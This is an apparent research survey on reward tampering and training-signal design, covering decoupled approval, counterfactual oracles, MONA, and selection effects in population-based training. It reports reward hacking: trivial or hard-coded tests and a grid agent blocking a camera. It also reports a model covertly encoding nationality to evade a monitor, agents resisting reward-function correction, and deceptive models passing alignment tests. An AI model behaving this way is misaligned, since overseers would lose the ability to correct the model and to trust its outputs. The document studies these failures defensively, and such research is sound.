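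Decoupling keeps training from reinforcing tampering, but it doesn't stop an agent from tampering in the first place. REALab restores the blocks at the start of each episode, so no corruption outlasts the episode. Rohin Shah points out that in many real settings nobody could undo the damage. If an agent rewrote its scoring code while exploring, every later score might be wrong. He thinks decoupling should work better where each act of tampering does little harm and only many of them together would be serious. Removing the incentive to tamper might also help more with a future system that reasons about its actions in advance, since it might never try tampering at all.

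### Later tests

No published experiment appears to have tested decoupled approval on a language model. A direct test would let a model take actions that could change its recorded scores, such as editing a file of ratings, while the overseer scored a separately drawn action. One practical obstacle is that developers often reward language models for results, such as whether a program passes its tests. In decoupled approval the agent may never execute the action being scored, so there may be no result to check.

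*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), also led by Uesato, connects decoupling with work on language models by describing it as an especially pure form of process-based feedback, which scores individual steps instead of the final outcome. It argues that an action may still change what a user later prefers, but too late to affect that action's score, so training doesn't reinforce that influence.

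The closest language-model experiment is in *MONA*, and it is a reason for caution about frozen copies. The researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to process invented loan applications in two steps. The model was supposed to summarise an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the summary alone. The correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, which matched the applicants' finances only 70% of the time. The model could therefore score higher by covertly encoding nationality in the summary.

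In one version, a frozen model read the summary and made the decision, and the result of that decision became the approval for the summary. This kept the model being trained from coordinating with its later self, but it could still learn to influence the frozen model. It began to describe the same facts more or less favourably depending on nationality, and the frozen model's decisions changed with the tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the decisions changed too.

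*MONA* calls this arrangement "conceptually related to decoupled approval", but the arrangement lacks the independent draw. Approval was based on the consequences of the same summary that training then reinforced. The failure is therefore not evidence against Uesato and colleagues' algorithms, but it does show that a model can exploit a frozen copy that acts on its output, even if the copy never gives a score.

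## Scoring an action without its consequences

Decoupled approval protects the training signal by asking the overseer about an action other than the one executed. A designer can instead score the executed action but prevent some of its consequences from affecting the score. Depending on the task, the score may exclude only the action's effects on the reward function, the reactions of people who read the model's answer, or everything that happens after the current step.

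### Planning with the current reward function

A reward function is usually a computer program, so an agent that can change the program can raise its own rewards. Suppose that the function R(s; φ) gives each state s a reward that depends on adjustable parameters φ. An agent at step 0 would ordinarily choose the plan with the highest expected value of

R(s₁; φ₁) + R(s₂; φ₂) + R(s₃; φ₃) + …

The alternative is to judge every future state by the parameters as they stand at the moment of planning:

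R(s₁; φ₀) + R(s₂; φ₀) + R(s₃; φ₀) + …

The agent uses a model of the world to simulate where each plan leads, then scores the simulated states with its current reward function, φ₀. Its next action can change later reward functions, from φ₁ onward, but not φ₀, so the agent gains nothing by rewriting the function. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this approach in 2007 for programs that can modify their own code. Everitt and colleagues call it current-RF (reward function) optimisation in their work on reward tampering.

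They illustrate it with a grid world in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function starts out rewarding rocks instead. The agent can change what each object is worth by standing on certain tiles. It can also visit a user, who sets both values correctly. Suppose that a rock is worth 1 point and a diamond −1 at the start, that there are two rocks and one diamond, and that only the final state counts:

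| Plan | Score by the function in force at the end | Score by the current function |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the rocks | 2 | 2 |
| Make diamonds worth 1 as well, then collect everything | 3 | 1 |
| Let the user correct the function, then collect the diamond | 1 | −1 |

Tampering is the best choice for an ordinary agent but not for one that plans with the current function, because collecting the diamond would lower that agent's score by one point.

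But this agent also has a reason to resist correction. Once the user fixes the function, the agent will plan with the new version and collect the diamond, which the current function counts as a loss. If the agent foresees this, it avoids the user and collects rocks. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents will tend to protect their goals for this reason.

Another version of the agent ignores such changes when it plans. It assumes that the current function will guide all its later actions, although it will replan with whatever function is then in force. It neither seeks out nor avoids the user, because it expects to keep collecting rocks either way. If its route happens to pass the user, the user corrects it and it then collects the diamond.

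This version can undo its own work, for example by pushing rocks into the goal area and later removing them to make room for diamonds. It also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidental damage or to seek correction. Everitt and colleagues therefore think the choice between the two versions depends on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it.

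The learning algorithm may determine this choice without anyone intending it. Q-learning computes its target as if the agent will take the best next action by its present estimates, so it may naturally ignore later changes to the reward function. SARSA, a related algorithm, uses the next action the agent actually takes, and some variants may learn to take those changes into account.

Even the version of the agent that ignores changes to its reward function can have a reason to tamper with it if the function affects the world directly. For example, if people can read the function, the agent may rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate.

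Planning with the current reward function stops an agent from gaining credit by changing that function, but not by tampering with its inputs. An agent that tapes pictures of diamonds to its camera lens still gets credit for them under the current function. One remedy is to base the reward on the agent's own estimate of where the diamonds are. That estimate must also predict what the camera will show once the lens is clear, which favors estimates that track the real diamonds. The reward function must then interpret the agent's internal estimates correctly, which may be hard.

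Unlike decoupled approval, this design doesn't need a separate judgement from an overseer at every step, but it does need a model of the world good enough for planning.

Everitt and colleagues also describe a way for an agent to plan for corrections without resisting them. The agent uses the reward function that people would have arrived at if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy. In the grid world, that policy might be to go to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have set the function to reward diamonds, so it collects diamonds. However, the agent may ignore a real correction that people would not have made under the harmless policy, such as a change made because the agent's own behaviour caused an unexpected problem.

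### Forecasts that nobody reads

The same counterfactual reasoning applies to question-answering systems, whose forecasts can cause the events they predict. In their 2019 paper on safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues note that if people trust a forecast that a company's stock will soon be worthless, the forecast may bankrupt the company.

Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast. If a published forecast puts the chance above 50%, depositors withdraw their money and the bank certainly fails. Otherwise they do nothing. The forecaster's penalty is again the squared difference between its forecast and the outcome.

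| Forecast of failure | Expected penalty if depositors read it | Expected penalty if nobody reads it |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.98 |

A forecaster that learns from published forecasts scores best by announcing that the bank will fail, because the announcement causes the failure. A stop-gradient may not prevent this. A forecast of failure and a forecast of a 2% chance of failure are both accurate once published, so training could settle on either. If the forecaster is scored only on forecasts that nobody reads, 2% is clearly the better answer.

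*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) turned this into a design called a counterfactual oracle. An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. With a small probability ε, an "erasure" hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and an automated system waits for the outcome and scores the answer. Otherwise, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads its answer.

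If the question is about a quantity F and the oracle answers o, its expected reward is

ε × E[S(F, o) | erasure]

where S is a scoring rule that gives the best average score to the true expected value. Since nobody reads an erased answer, F cannot depend on o in the cases that count. The oracle therefore does best by giving the value it expects F to have if nobody reads the answer. It must not be able to tell in advance whether an erasure will occur. If it knew that people would read an answer, its reward would be zero whatever it said, and it would have no reason to answer well.

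Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a forecast was published, the company earned 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the forecast. For example, if the network forecasts 6 for a company that would have earned 6, and the forecast is published, the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The only forecast that would come true after publication is 10.5, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

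The network learned to predict the profits without a forecast, so its error fell to zero on erased answers but not on published ones. At the end of training, its published forecasts would be about 23% below the profits that followed, because they described a world without forecasts. This error is a drawback for an investor but can be an advantage for warnings. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, people who ask about future risks want forecasts that lead someone to prevent the predicted harm.

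The main drawback is that the oracle learns only from answers that nobody reads. Suppose it needs 1,000 scored answers to become accurate. With an erasure rate of 1%, people have to ask about 100,000 questions. With a rate of 50%, about 2,000 questions are enough, but nobody gets to read half of the answers. In both cases, training requires 1,000 unread answers, and each one can be scored only once the outcome is known. If the oracle predicts profits three months ahead, it can't learn from a forecast until three months later.

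People must also be willing to go without an erased answer. If they respond to an erasure by putting the same question to a second oracle, the first can base its prediction on the effects of the second's answer. In the bank example, a second oracle might announce that the bank will fail and cause a run, so the first would score better by predicting failure too. The same could happen if several firms ran their own oracles with separate erasures. Scoring an erased answer may also require an experiment that people might otherwise skip. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to try the treatment.

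*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes erasing answers only in the world model that the system uses for planning. People can then read every real answer, but the forecasts depend on how well that model represents a world in which people don't read the answers.

A system can also do this without a reward function. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, describes a predictor that sees a special message after each erasure and always predicts what would come next if that message had just appeared. Comparing this prediction with an ordinary one shows how much the forecast could change the outcome. For the company above, the predictions would be 6 and 10.5, so publishing the forecast could add up to 4.5.

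For questions that must be answered, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest an oracle that may only choose from a short list of answers known to be safe. People read all of its answers, so it can still make self-fulfilling forecasts. It is best suited to questions whose right answer doesn't change when people hear it.

Erasing the answer closes the channel path, which runs from the answer through its readers to its score, as long as the answer cannot affect the automated scorer. Scoring the answer against a measured outcome, rather than by someone's opinion of it, closes the persuasion path too. Decoupled approval scores an action that the agent may never execute, whereas a counterfactual oracle is scored on the answer it gave, on an occasion when nobody could use that answer.

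### MONA: foresight from the overseer

Erasure works for questions with outcomes that a machine can check, but not for an agent whose actions have to take effect. *MONA*, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in January 2025, deals with such agents. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In each state s, the agent learns to choose the action a with the highest value of

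r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where r is the immediate reward and A is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how much the action will help later on. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds to r the rewards that the agent really receives at later steps. In MONA, the overseer supplies all the foresight and must not base it on how the action turned out.

Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Valid tests earn 0.1, whether they are thorough or trivial. The program would pass all the trivial tests and earn 1, but only 70% of the thorough ones and earn 0.7. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the test-writing step with 1.1 for trivial tests and 0.8 for thorough ones. MONA credits it with 0.1 in both cases, so the agent gains nothing from making its later work easier, but it also gains nothing from writing thorough tests unless the overseer's approval rewards them.

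The agent can still become better than its overseer at the task. If A is the value that an expert would go on to achieve after the action, the agent picks the best next step on the assumption that the expert will then take over. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent doing this at every step performs at least as well as the expert. However, the agent is unlikely to learn a good plan whose point its overseer cannot see. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned that move, because no human overseer would have approved it.

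### Three experiments

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Both methods received the same rewards within each setting, and the main difference was whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

In the first setting, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program. A fixed copy of the same model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The model was already good at such problems, so it was prompted to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

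After about 500 training steps, ordinary reinforcement learning had taught the model to write trivial tests. For a sorting problem, the model wrote a program that returned its input unchanged, and it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs with each method, models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher on their own tests, but models trained with MONA scored higher on separate tests that they never saw.

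The second setting was the loan task, in which the model decides from its own summary. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that used only finances, and was right 70% of the time, could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA came close to this limit in five runs. Ordinary reinforcement learning came close to a perfect score, although a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality found almost none in the summaries. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary model's rewards fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed.

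In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still hid the information in the tone of its summaries. The researchers suspect the model rarely mentioned nationality even before this training, and so learned the hidden signal first. Removing the monitor would therefore probably not have stopped the model from encoding nationality.

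The third setting was the grid world where an agent can block a camera and push in two blocks instead of one. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives exact rates for two neural-network agents, taken from data released by the MONA researchers. These rates confirm the published contrast but don't come from an independent training run. Heath also trained new agents with an approval signal learned from examples, and the last column shows the best of them.

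| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA with perfect approval | MONA with learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Did the task as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

MONA works even if the agent has already discovered the cheat. When the researchers started training from a policy that always cheated, MONA removed the cheating in about as many steps as it takes to learn the task from scratch.

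Heath's learned approval was the predicted probability that an action was part of intended behaviour, minus the predicted probability that it was part of cheating. The resulting agents never cheated, but they usually failed at the task, which left them little opportunity to cheat. Heath also trained them for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most configurations only once. Longer training might teach them the task or lead them to cheat, so the result is weak evidence about whether MONA stays safe with an imperfect overseer.

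### What a single step can still do

MONA removes the reward for cheating that takes several steps, but not for cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. A penalty on long programs removed the incentive to do this, but MONA itself did not. The agent can also get more reward by making an action look better to the overseer than it is, just as a policy can learn to persuade a model that judges its answers.

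How much this matters depends on the size of a step. The overseer can probably judge a single click, but a month of work can include a whole scheme. The researchers advise keeping each step small enough that the overseer can evaluate it accurately and that it can't do unacceptable damage on its own.

MONA closes the channel path only for effects that reach the feedback after the current step. Unlike decoupled approval, it scores the action that the agent executes. If that action can change its own score before the score is recorded, training reinforces the tampering, as it did for the agents trained on ordinary approval in REALab. An overseer who records the approval before the action takes effect would protect that part of the score, but the action could still tamper with the immediate reward r.

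The approval must also not depend on information about outcomes, which can leak in indirectly. Suppose an overseer of the loan task uses a prediction market to forecast how well each summary will do. Traders may notice the hidden signs of nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer then approves the summary without knowing why it will succeed, and the agent still learns to hide signs of nationality in its summaries.

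Even with a careful overseer, MONA does not guarantee safety. Steps that each look best on their own might add up to a harmful plan. A model that has acquired its own goals could also use a single action to commit its later behaviour to them. MONA does not reward such long-term planning, but other parts of training might favour models that do it. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they considered too weak to need it.

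### When the overseer is the same model

An agent can learn to outperform its overseer even if both start as the same model, partly because recognising a good action is often easier than producing one. In an online discussion of *MONA*, a reader suggested testing whether the overseer would do just as well by choosing the actions itself. The researchers replied that their agents' true scores had risen during training, so the agents had become better than the model they started from, and therefore better than the overseer if that model was also the overseer.

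The researchers added two qualifications. Some of the feedback, such as whether a program passed its tests, did not come from a model. And in the programming task, the agent was prompted to program badly but the rater was not, so the rater was stronger than the agent from the start.

Another reader asked whether copies of the agent with more time to think could act as judges, so that the judges would improve along with the agent. Rohin Shah, one of the researchers, thought a person or a simple model would be enough to oversee a weak agent. He would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each action, to catch simple mistakes. Another participant proposed having copies of the agent debate which step is best, with a further copy, trained to imitate a human judge, deciding between them. This participant briefly mentioned that the copies might collude, but the main condition was that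 the agent couldn't too easily fool a person helped by AI debaters. The participant thought this was a fairly safe assumption for agents that are not yet superhuman and whose reasoning is not extremely long.

In the experiments, the raters' weights stayed fixed, so updating the agent did not change them. If current copies of the agent served as raters, each update would also change the raters, as it would under decoupled approval with the same setup. MONA would still remove the reward for setting up later steps, but it would not keep the standard of approval from drifting.

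## Selection across many updates, and swapping learners between environments

MONA keeps later rewards out of each update, and a stop-gradient keeps the learner's influence on its target out of the gradient. But developers usually train several learners, compare their scores and keep the best, and this comparison can favour behaviour that no update reinforced. Krueger and colleagues demonstrated this selection effect in 2020 with learners that change the data they later receive.

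### Learners that change their own data

Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's data that the learner itself causes. For example, a news site's recommender that is meant to predict what readers will click can become more accurate by learning more about them, but also by driving away the readers it predicts badly or by narrowing the interests of those who stay. Some of these shifts are welcome, such as when a collision-warning system changes its own data by preventing the crashes it predicts.

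Statisticians study the same loop under the name "performative prediction". *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) extends the theory to data that also drift for reasons the model does not influence.

Ordinary training hides this incentive because an update on today's predictions doesn't depend on who visits tomorrow. Krueger and colleagues built two very simple environments, which they call unit tests, to find out which training methods reveal it.

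### A prisoner's dilemma against oneself

In the prediction test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so predicting zero for each minimizes the present error. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, a prediction just above 0.5 on average adds about 0.25 to the present squared error and takes 1 off the next one. Ordinary gradient descent does not take this later reduction into account.

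The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous action:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating at the current step, but it lowers the next step's reward by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −½. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the agent should care only about the present reward and defect. An agent that mostly cooperates fails the test because it sacrifices present reward to improve its future circumstances.

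Agents trained one at a time with a simple policy gradient almost always passed the tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel and compares them at regular intervals. It replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, including their weights, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, learners often failed both tests, although neither the reward nor the updates inside each learner had changed. In the prisoner's dilemma, learners failed more often when the comparisons were frequent.

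The outer loop scored each agent only on its reward at the last step before a comparison, but cooperation could persist even when agents were compared after every step. An example with five agents, adapted from one by Krueger and colleagues, shows how. All five cooperate until agent 1 starts defecting. After every step, the best agent's policy replaces the worst agent's, and there are no other updates.

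| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3 to 5 | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, ½ | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 2 becomes a defector |
| 2 | Defects, −½ | Defects, ½ | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 stays a defector |
| 3 | Defects, −½ | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 becomes a cooperator |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 stays a cooperator |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 2 becomes a cooperator |

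Defecting raises an agent's score once and then lowers it, so defection dies out. The outer loop never adds up rewards over time, but an agent that cooperates now has probably cooperated before, and that earlier cooperation raises its current score.

Krueger and colleagues separated the effect of this correlation from the more obvious explanation, that an outer loop looks further ahead. They replaced population-based training with a policy gradient that maximised total reward over the whole interval. The policy gradient also produced cooperation, but only when the interval was longer than one step.

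They also found that Q-learning can fail without any outer loop. With a discount factor of zero, it settled into mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. Whenever the estimated value of defecting rose above that of cooperating, the agent defected several times in a row. Every defection after the first earned −½, which pulled the estimate back down. This failure is related to the common-cause failure in decoupled Q-learning. It depended on an artificial start, in which the agent had a planted memory of one bad defection and began as if it had just cooperated. Without that start, Q-learning always learned to defect.

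### The recommender experiment

To see whether the same thing could happen in a less artificial task, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, and a small neural network predicts which type of article the user will click and puts one at the top of the page. Users who like the top article become more likely to return, and every user becomes slightly more interested in whatever the site put at the top.

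Each trial had 20 recommenders, each with its own users, and all the user populations started out the same. In one condition the recommenders trained separately. In the other, copies of the most accurate fifth replaced the least accurate fifth every ten steps. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials of each condition, with matched random seeds.

With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users changed faster, and users' interests moved further from where they started. After a few hundred steps, the site typically had only one type of user.

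The simulation guarantees that users change in both conditions, and a more accurate recommender might change them more simply by showing them what they like. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared the two methods at equal accuracy. Users shifted more under population-based training when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below 60%, perhaps because weak recommenders could not exploit the incentive. The pattern held as long as the users started evenly mixed and their loyalty changed faster than their interests. The experiment shows that selection can enlarge such shifts, but the simulation is too crude for estimating how much it would do so on a real site.

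### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, rotates N learners through N separate copies of the environment, moving each learner to the next copy after every step. If N is larger than the number of steps between comparisons, no learner returns to a copy before the outer loop has compared the learners. The next learner to use a copy inherits the effects of the previous learner's behaviour.

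This reverses the outcome of the five-agent example. A defector now keeps moving into environments that cooperators have just left, where it earns ½. A cooperator that follows a defector earns −1, so the outer loop replaces it with another defector. Within seven steps all five agents defect, as the designers intended.

In the unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen in learners trained without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with a comparison after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also stopped Q-learning from settling into cooperation in every run.

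Swapping learners between environments failed in the recommender experiment. Combined with population-based training, it made no clear difference to how fast or how far the users shifted, and without population-based training it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues consider it unsuitable there because the user populations diverge. A recommender that has adapted to sports fans may next face readers who want politics, for whom the best predictions are different.

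The method therefore assumes that the copies of the environment stay similar and don't affect one another. The second assumption would fail if users of different copies talked to each other. The method also removes only the advantage one learner has over others in the same population. If a developer compared whole populations, all cooperators would average 0 and all defectors −½, so the incentive to cooperate would return.

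### Choosing among runs with a frozen copy in the overseer

Suppose a company trains 20 versions of the transit model. In each run, a frozen copy of the model advises the person who labels the questions, and the company refreshes the copy every 1,000 steps. In one run, the model happens to drift towards vague answers about cost. Once the copy is refreshed, its vague advice makes the person's verdicts easier for the model to match. No update rewarded the vagueness for its effect on later labels, but if the company keeps the run whose model agrees best with its overseer, it may well choose this one.

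If the company never refreshed the copies, a run could not make its own labels easier in this way. Selection would still favour models that exploit the fixed copy's mistakes. The company would strengthen that selection if it also used the same copy, or a closely related model, to choose among checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), settings or whole runs.

Researchers already use outer loops of this kind. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) trained eight language models in parallel and let weak ones copy the weights of stronger ones. On logic puzzles with badly chosen initial settings, average test accuracy reached 76.4%, compared with 40.9% for eight separate runs. With well-tuned settings, accuracy was 77.6% with copying and 75.4% for separate runs. Automated checks scored the answers, and a model could not influence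 which puzzles came next, so the models had little opportunity for the kind of influence that Krueger and colleagues studied.

Without such a check, the training judge sometimes chooses the checkpoint too. *PragReST* (2026), a method for teaching models to understand implied meaning, uses the same base model to judge training and to choose the checkpoint. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) supports choosing checkpoints by the training judge's scores on questions kept out of training, and acknowledges that nobody had yet compared that judge with people or with other judges. New questions can reveal that a model has memorised the training questions, but when the same judge scores them, they can't reveal that the model has learned to persuade that judge.

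### What recent work has measured

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how much developers lose when they choose among runs using an overseer related to the one used in training, though several have measured parts of the problem.

Judge models favour related models. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured this bias towards student models trained on text from a model related to the judge. The bias averaged 23.6% when the judge itself had written the text, 8.9% when a model from the same series had, and 2.8% when the text came from a model in the same family but a different series. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also found that every family of judges it tested favoured candidates from its own family.

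These figures do not necessarily mean that the judge will choose badly between runs. If all the candidates are related to the judge and get the same bonus, the bonus cancels, much as an equal offset does in decoupled approval. The choice goes wrong when some runs have learned more of the traits the judge scores highly than others. That is plausible after training against a related judge, but neither study tested it.

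Selection can also exploit a measure without any change of weights. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) used frozen language models to rewrite programs for graphics processors, and a simple loop kept each new version that ran faster on a few measured configurations. The loop therefore selected programs rather than learners. Of the 53 programs that beat the original on those configurations, 16 showed no worthwhile gain on a held-out one. Two of the 16 had reached the limits of the hardware. Many of the others had special code for the measured configurations, including one that ran about eight times as fast as the original on those but 10% slower on the held-out one. Blind selection was not the only cause, because the models saw the scores and could aim at them.

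*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a loop that chose prompts by a judge's score and drifted towards wording that the judge scored highly. Efforts to improve a judge had a similar problem, as its agreement with experts reached 80% on the ten cases used to tune it but only 51.9% on the full set of 54.

Selection partly rewards luck. In an experiment from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), two identical models scored 1,052 and 1,069 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two answers is better. A developer who published only the better score would have gained 17 points by chance. Two different versions of another model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Meta had 27 private versions on the site before it released Llama 4.

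*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures this kind of inflation by using half of the test items to choose a checkpoint, then comparing that checkpoint's gains on the two halves. This method detects gains that come from luck with particular items, but it would not detect a judge's systematic errors if the same judge scored both halves.

### Is selection safer than training?

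Selection is usually a weaker pressure than training, and a developer who never compared models could not reject bad ones. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, supports this with an example. Suppose that 10% of training runs produce an aligned model, one with the goals its developers intended, and that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones pass a test. If the developers discard every model that fails and start again with another training method, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If they train against the test instead, and misaligned models easily learn to pass, the chance stays near 10%.

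The essay concedes that real developers don't choose at random. They use earlier scores to decide what to try next, which makes selection more like training.

A frozen copy in the overseer weakens the argument further. In the example, passing a second, equally accurate test with independent errors would raise the chance of alignment from 50% to 90%. If the second test made exactly the same errors as the first, the chance would stay at 50%. And if the developers had already used the test's judge to grade answers during training, misaligned models might have learned to satisfy it. If 90% of them passed, the same rate as for aligned models, passing would be no evidence of alignment, and the chance would be back at 10%.

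*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats developers' repeated testing and retraining as a selection pressure separate from reward. Tests can expose a model that only chases reward, for instance by offering it a high reward for harmful behaviour. A model with long-term aims of its own has a reason to refuse, because it needs to be deployed. If the tests can't identify such models, selection may favour them, even though they are the ones developers most want to reject.

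*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulated populations of models selected by their scores on an alignment test. When 10% of the available beliefs came from a deceptive group, which scored well but did harm, 31.8% of the final population's beliefs were deceptive. The two figures are not fully comparable because the final count includes harmful beliefs with a positive score from any group. The simulation contained no trained models, so it illustrates the argument but does not test it.

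A researcher could test this directly by training many runs against one frozen judge, then choosing among them once with that judge and once with a hidden answer key. The difference in accuracy between the two choices would be the accuracy lost by selecting with the same judge used in training.

Developers could also apply context swapping to the copies in the overseer, with each run's copies advising the overseer of a different run. A model that gave vague subanswers would then make another run's labels easier to match instead of its own. Nobody appears to have tried this. Swapping would not help if all the runs drifted in the same direction. As with the recommenders, a copy from a run that had developed differently might also give poor advice.
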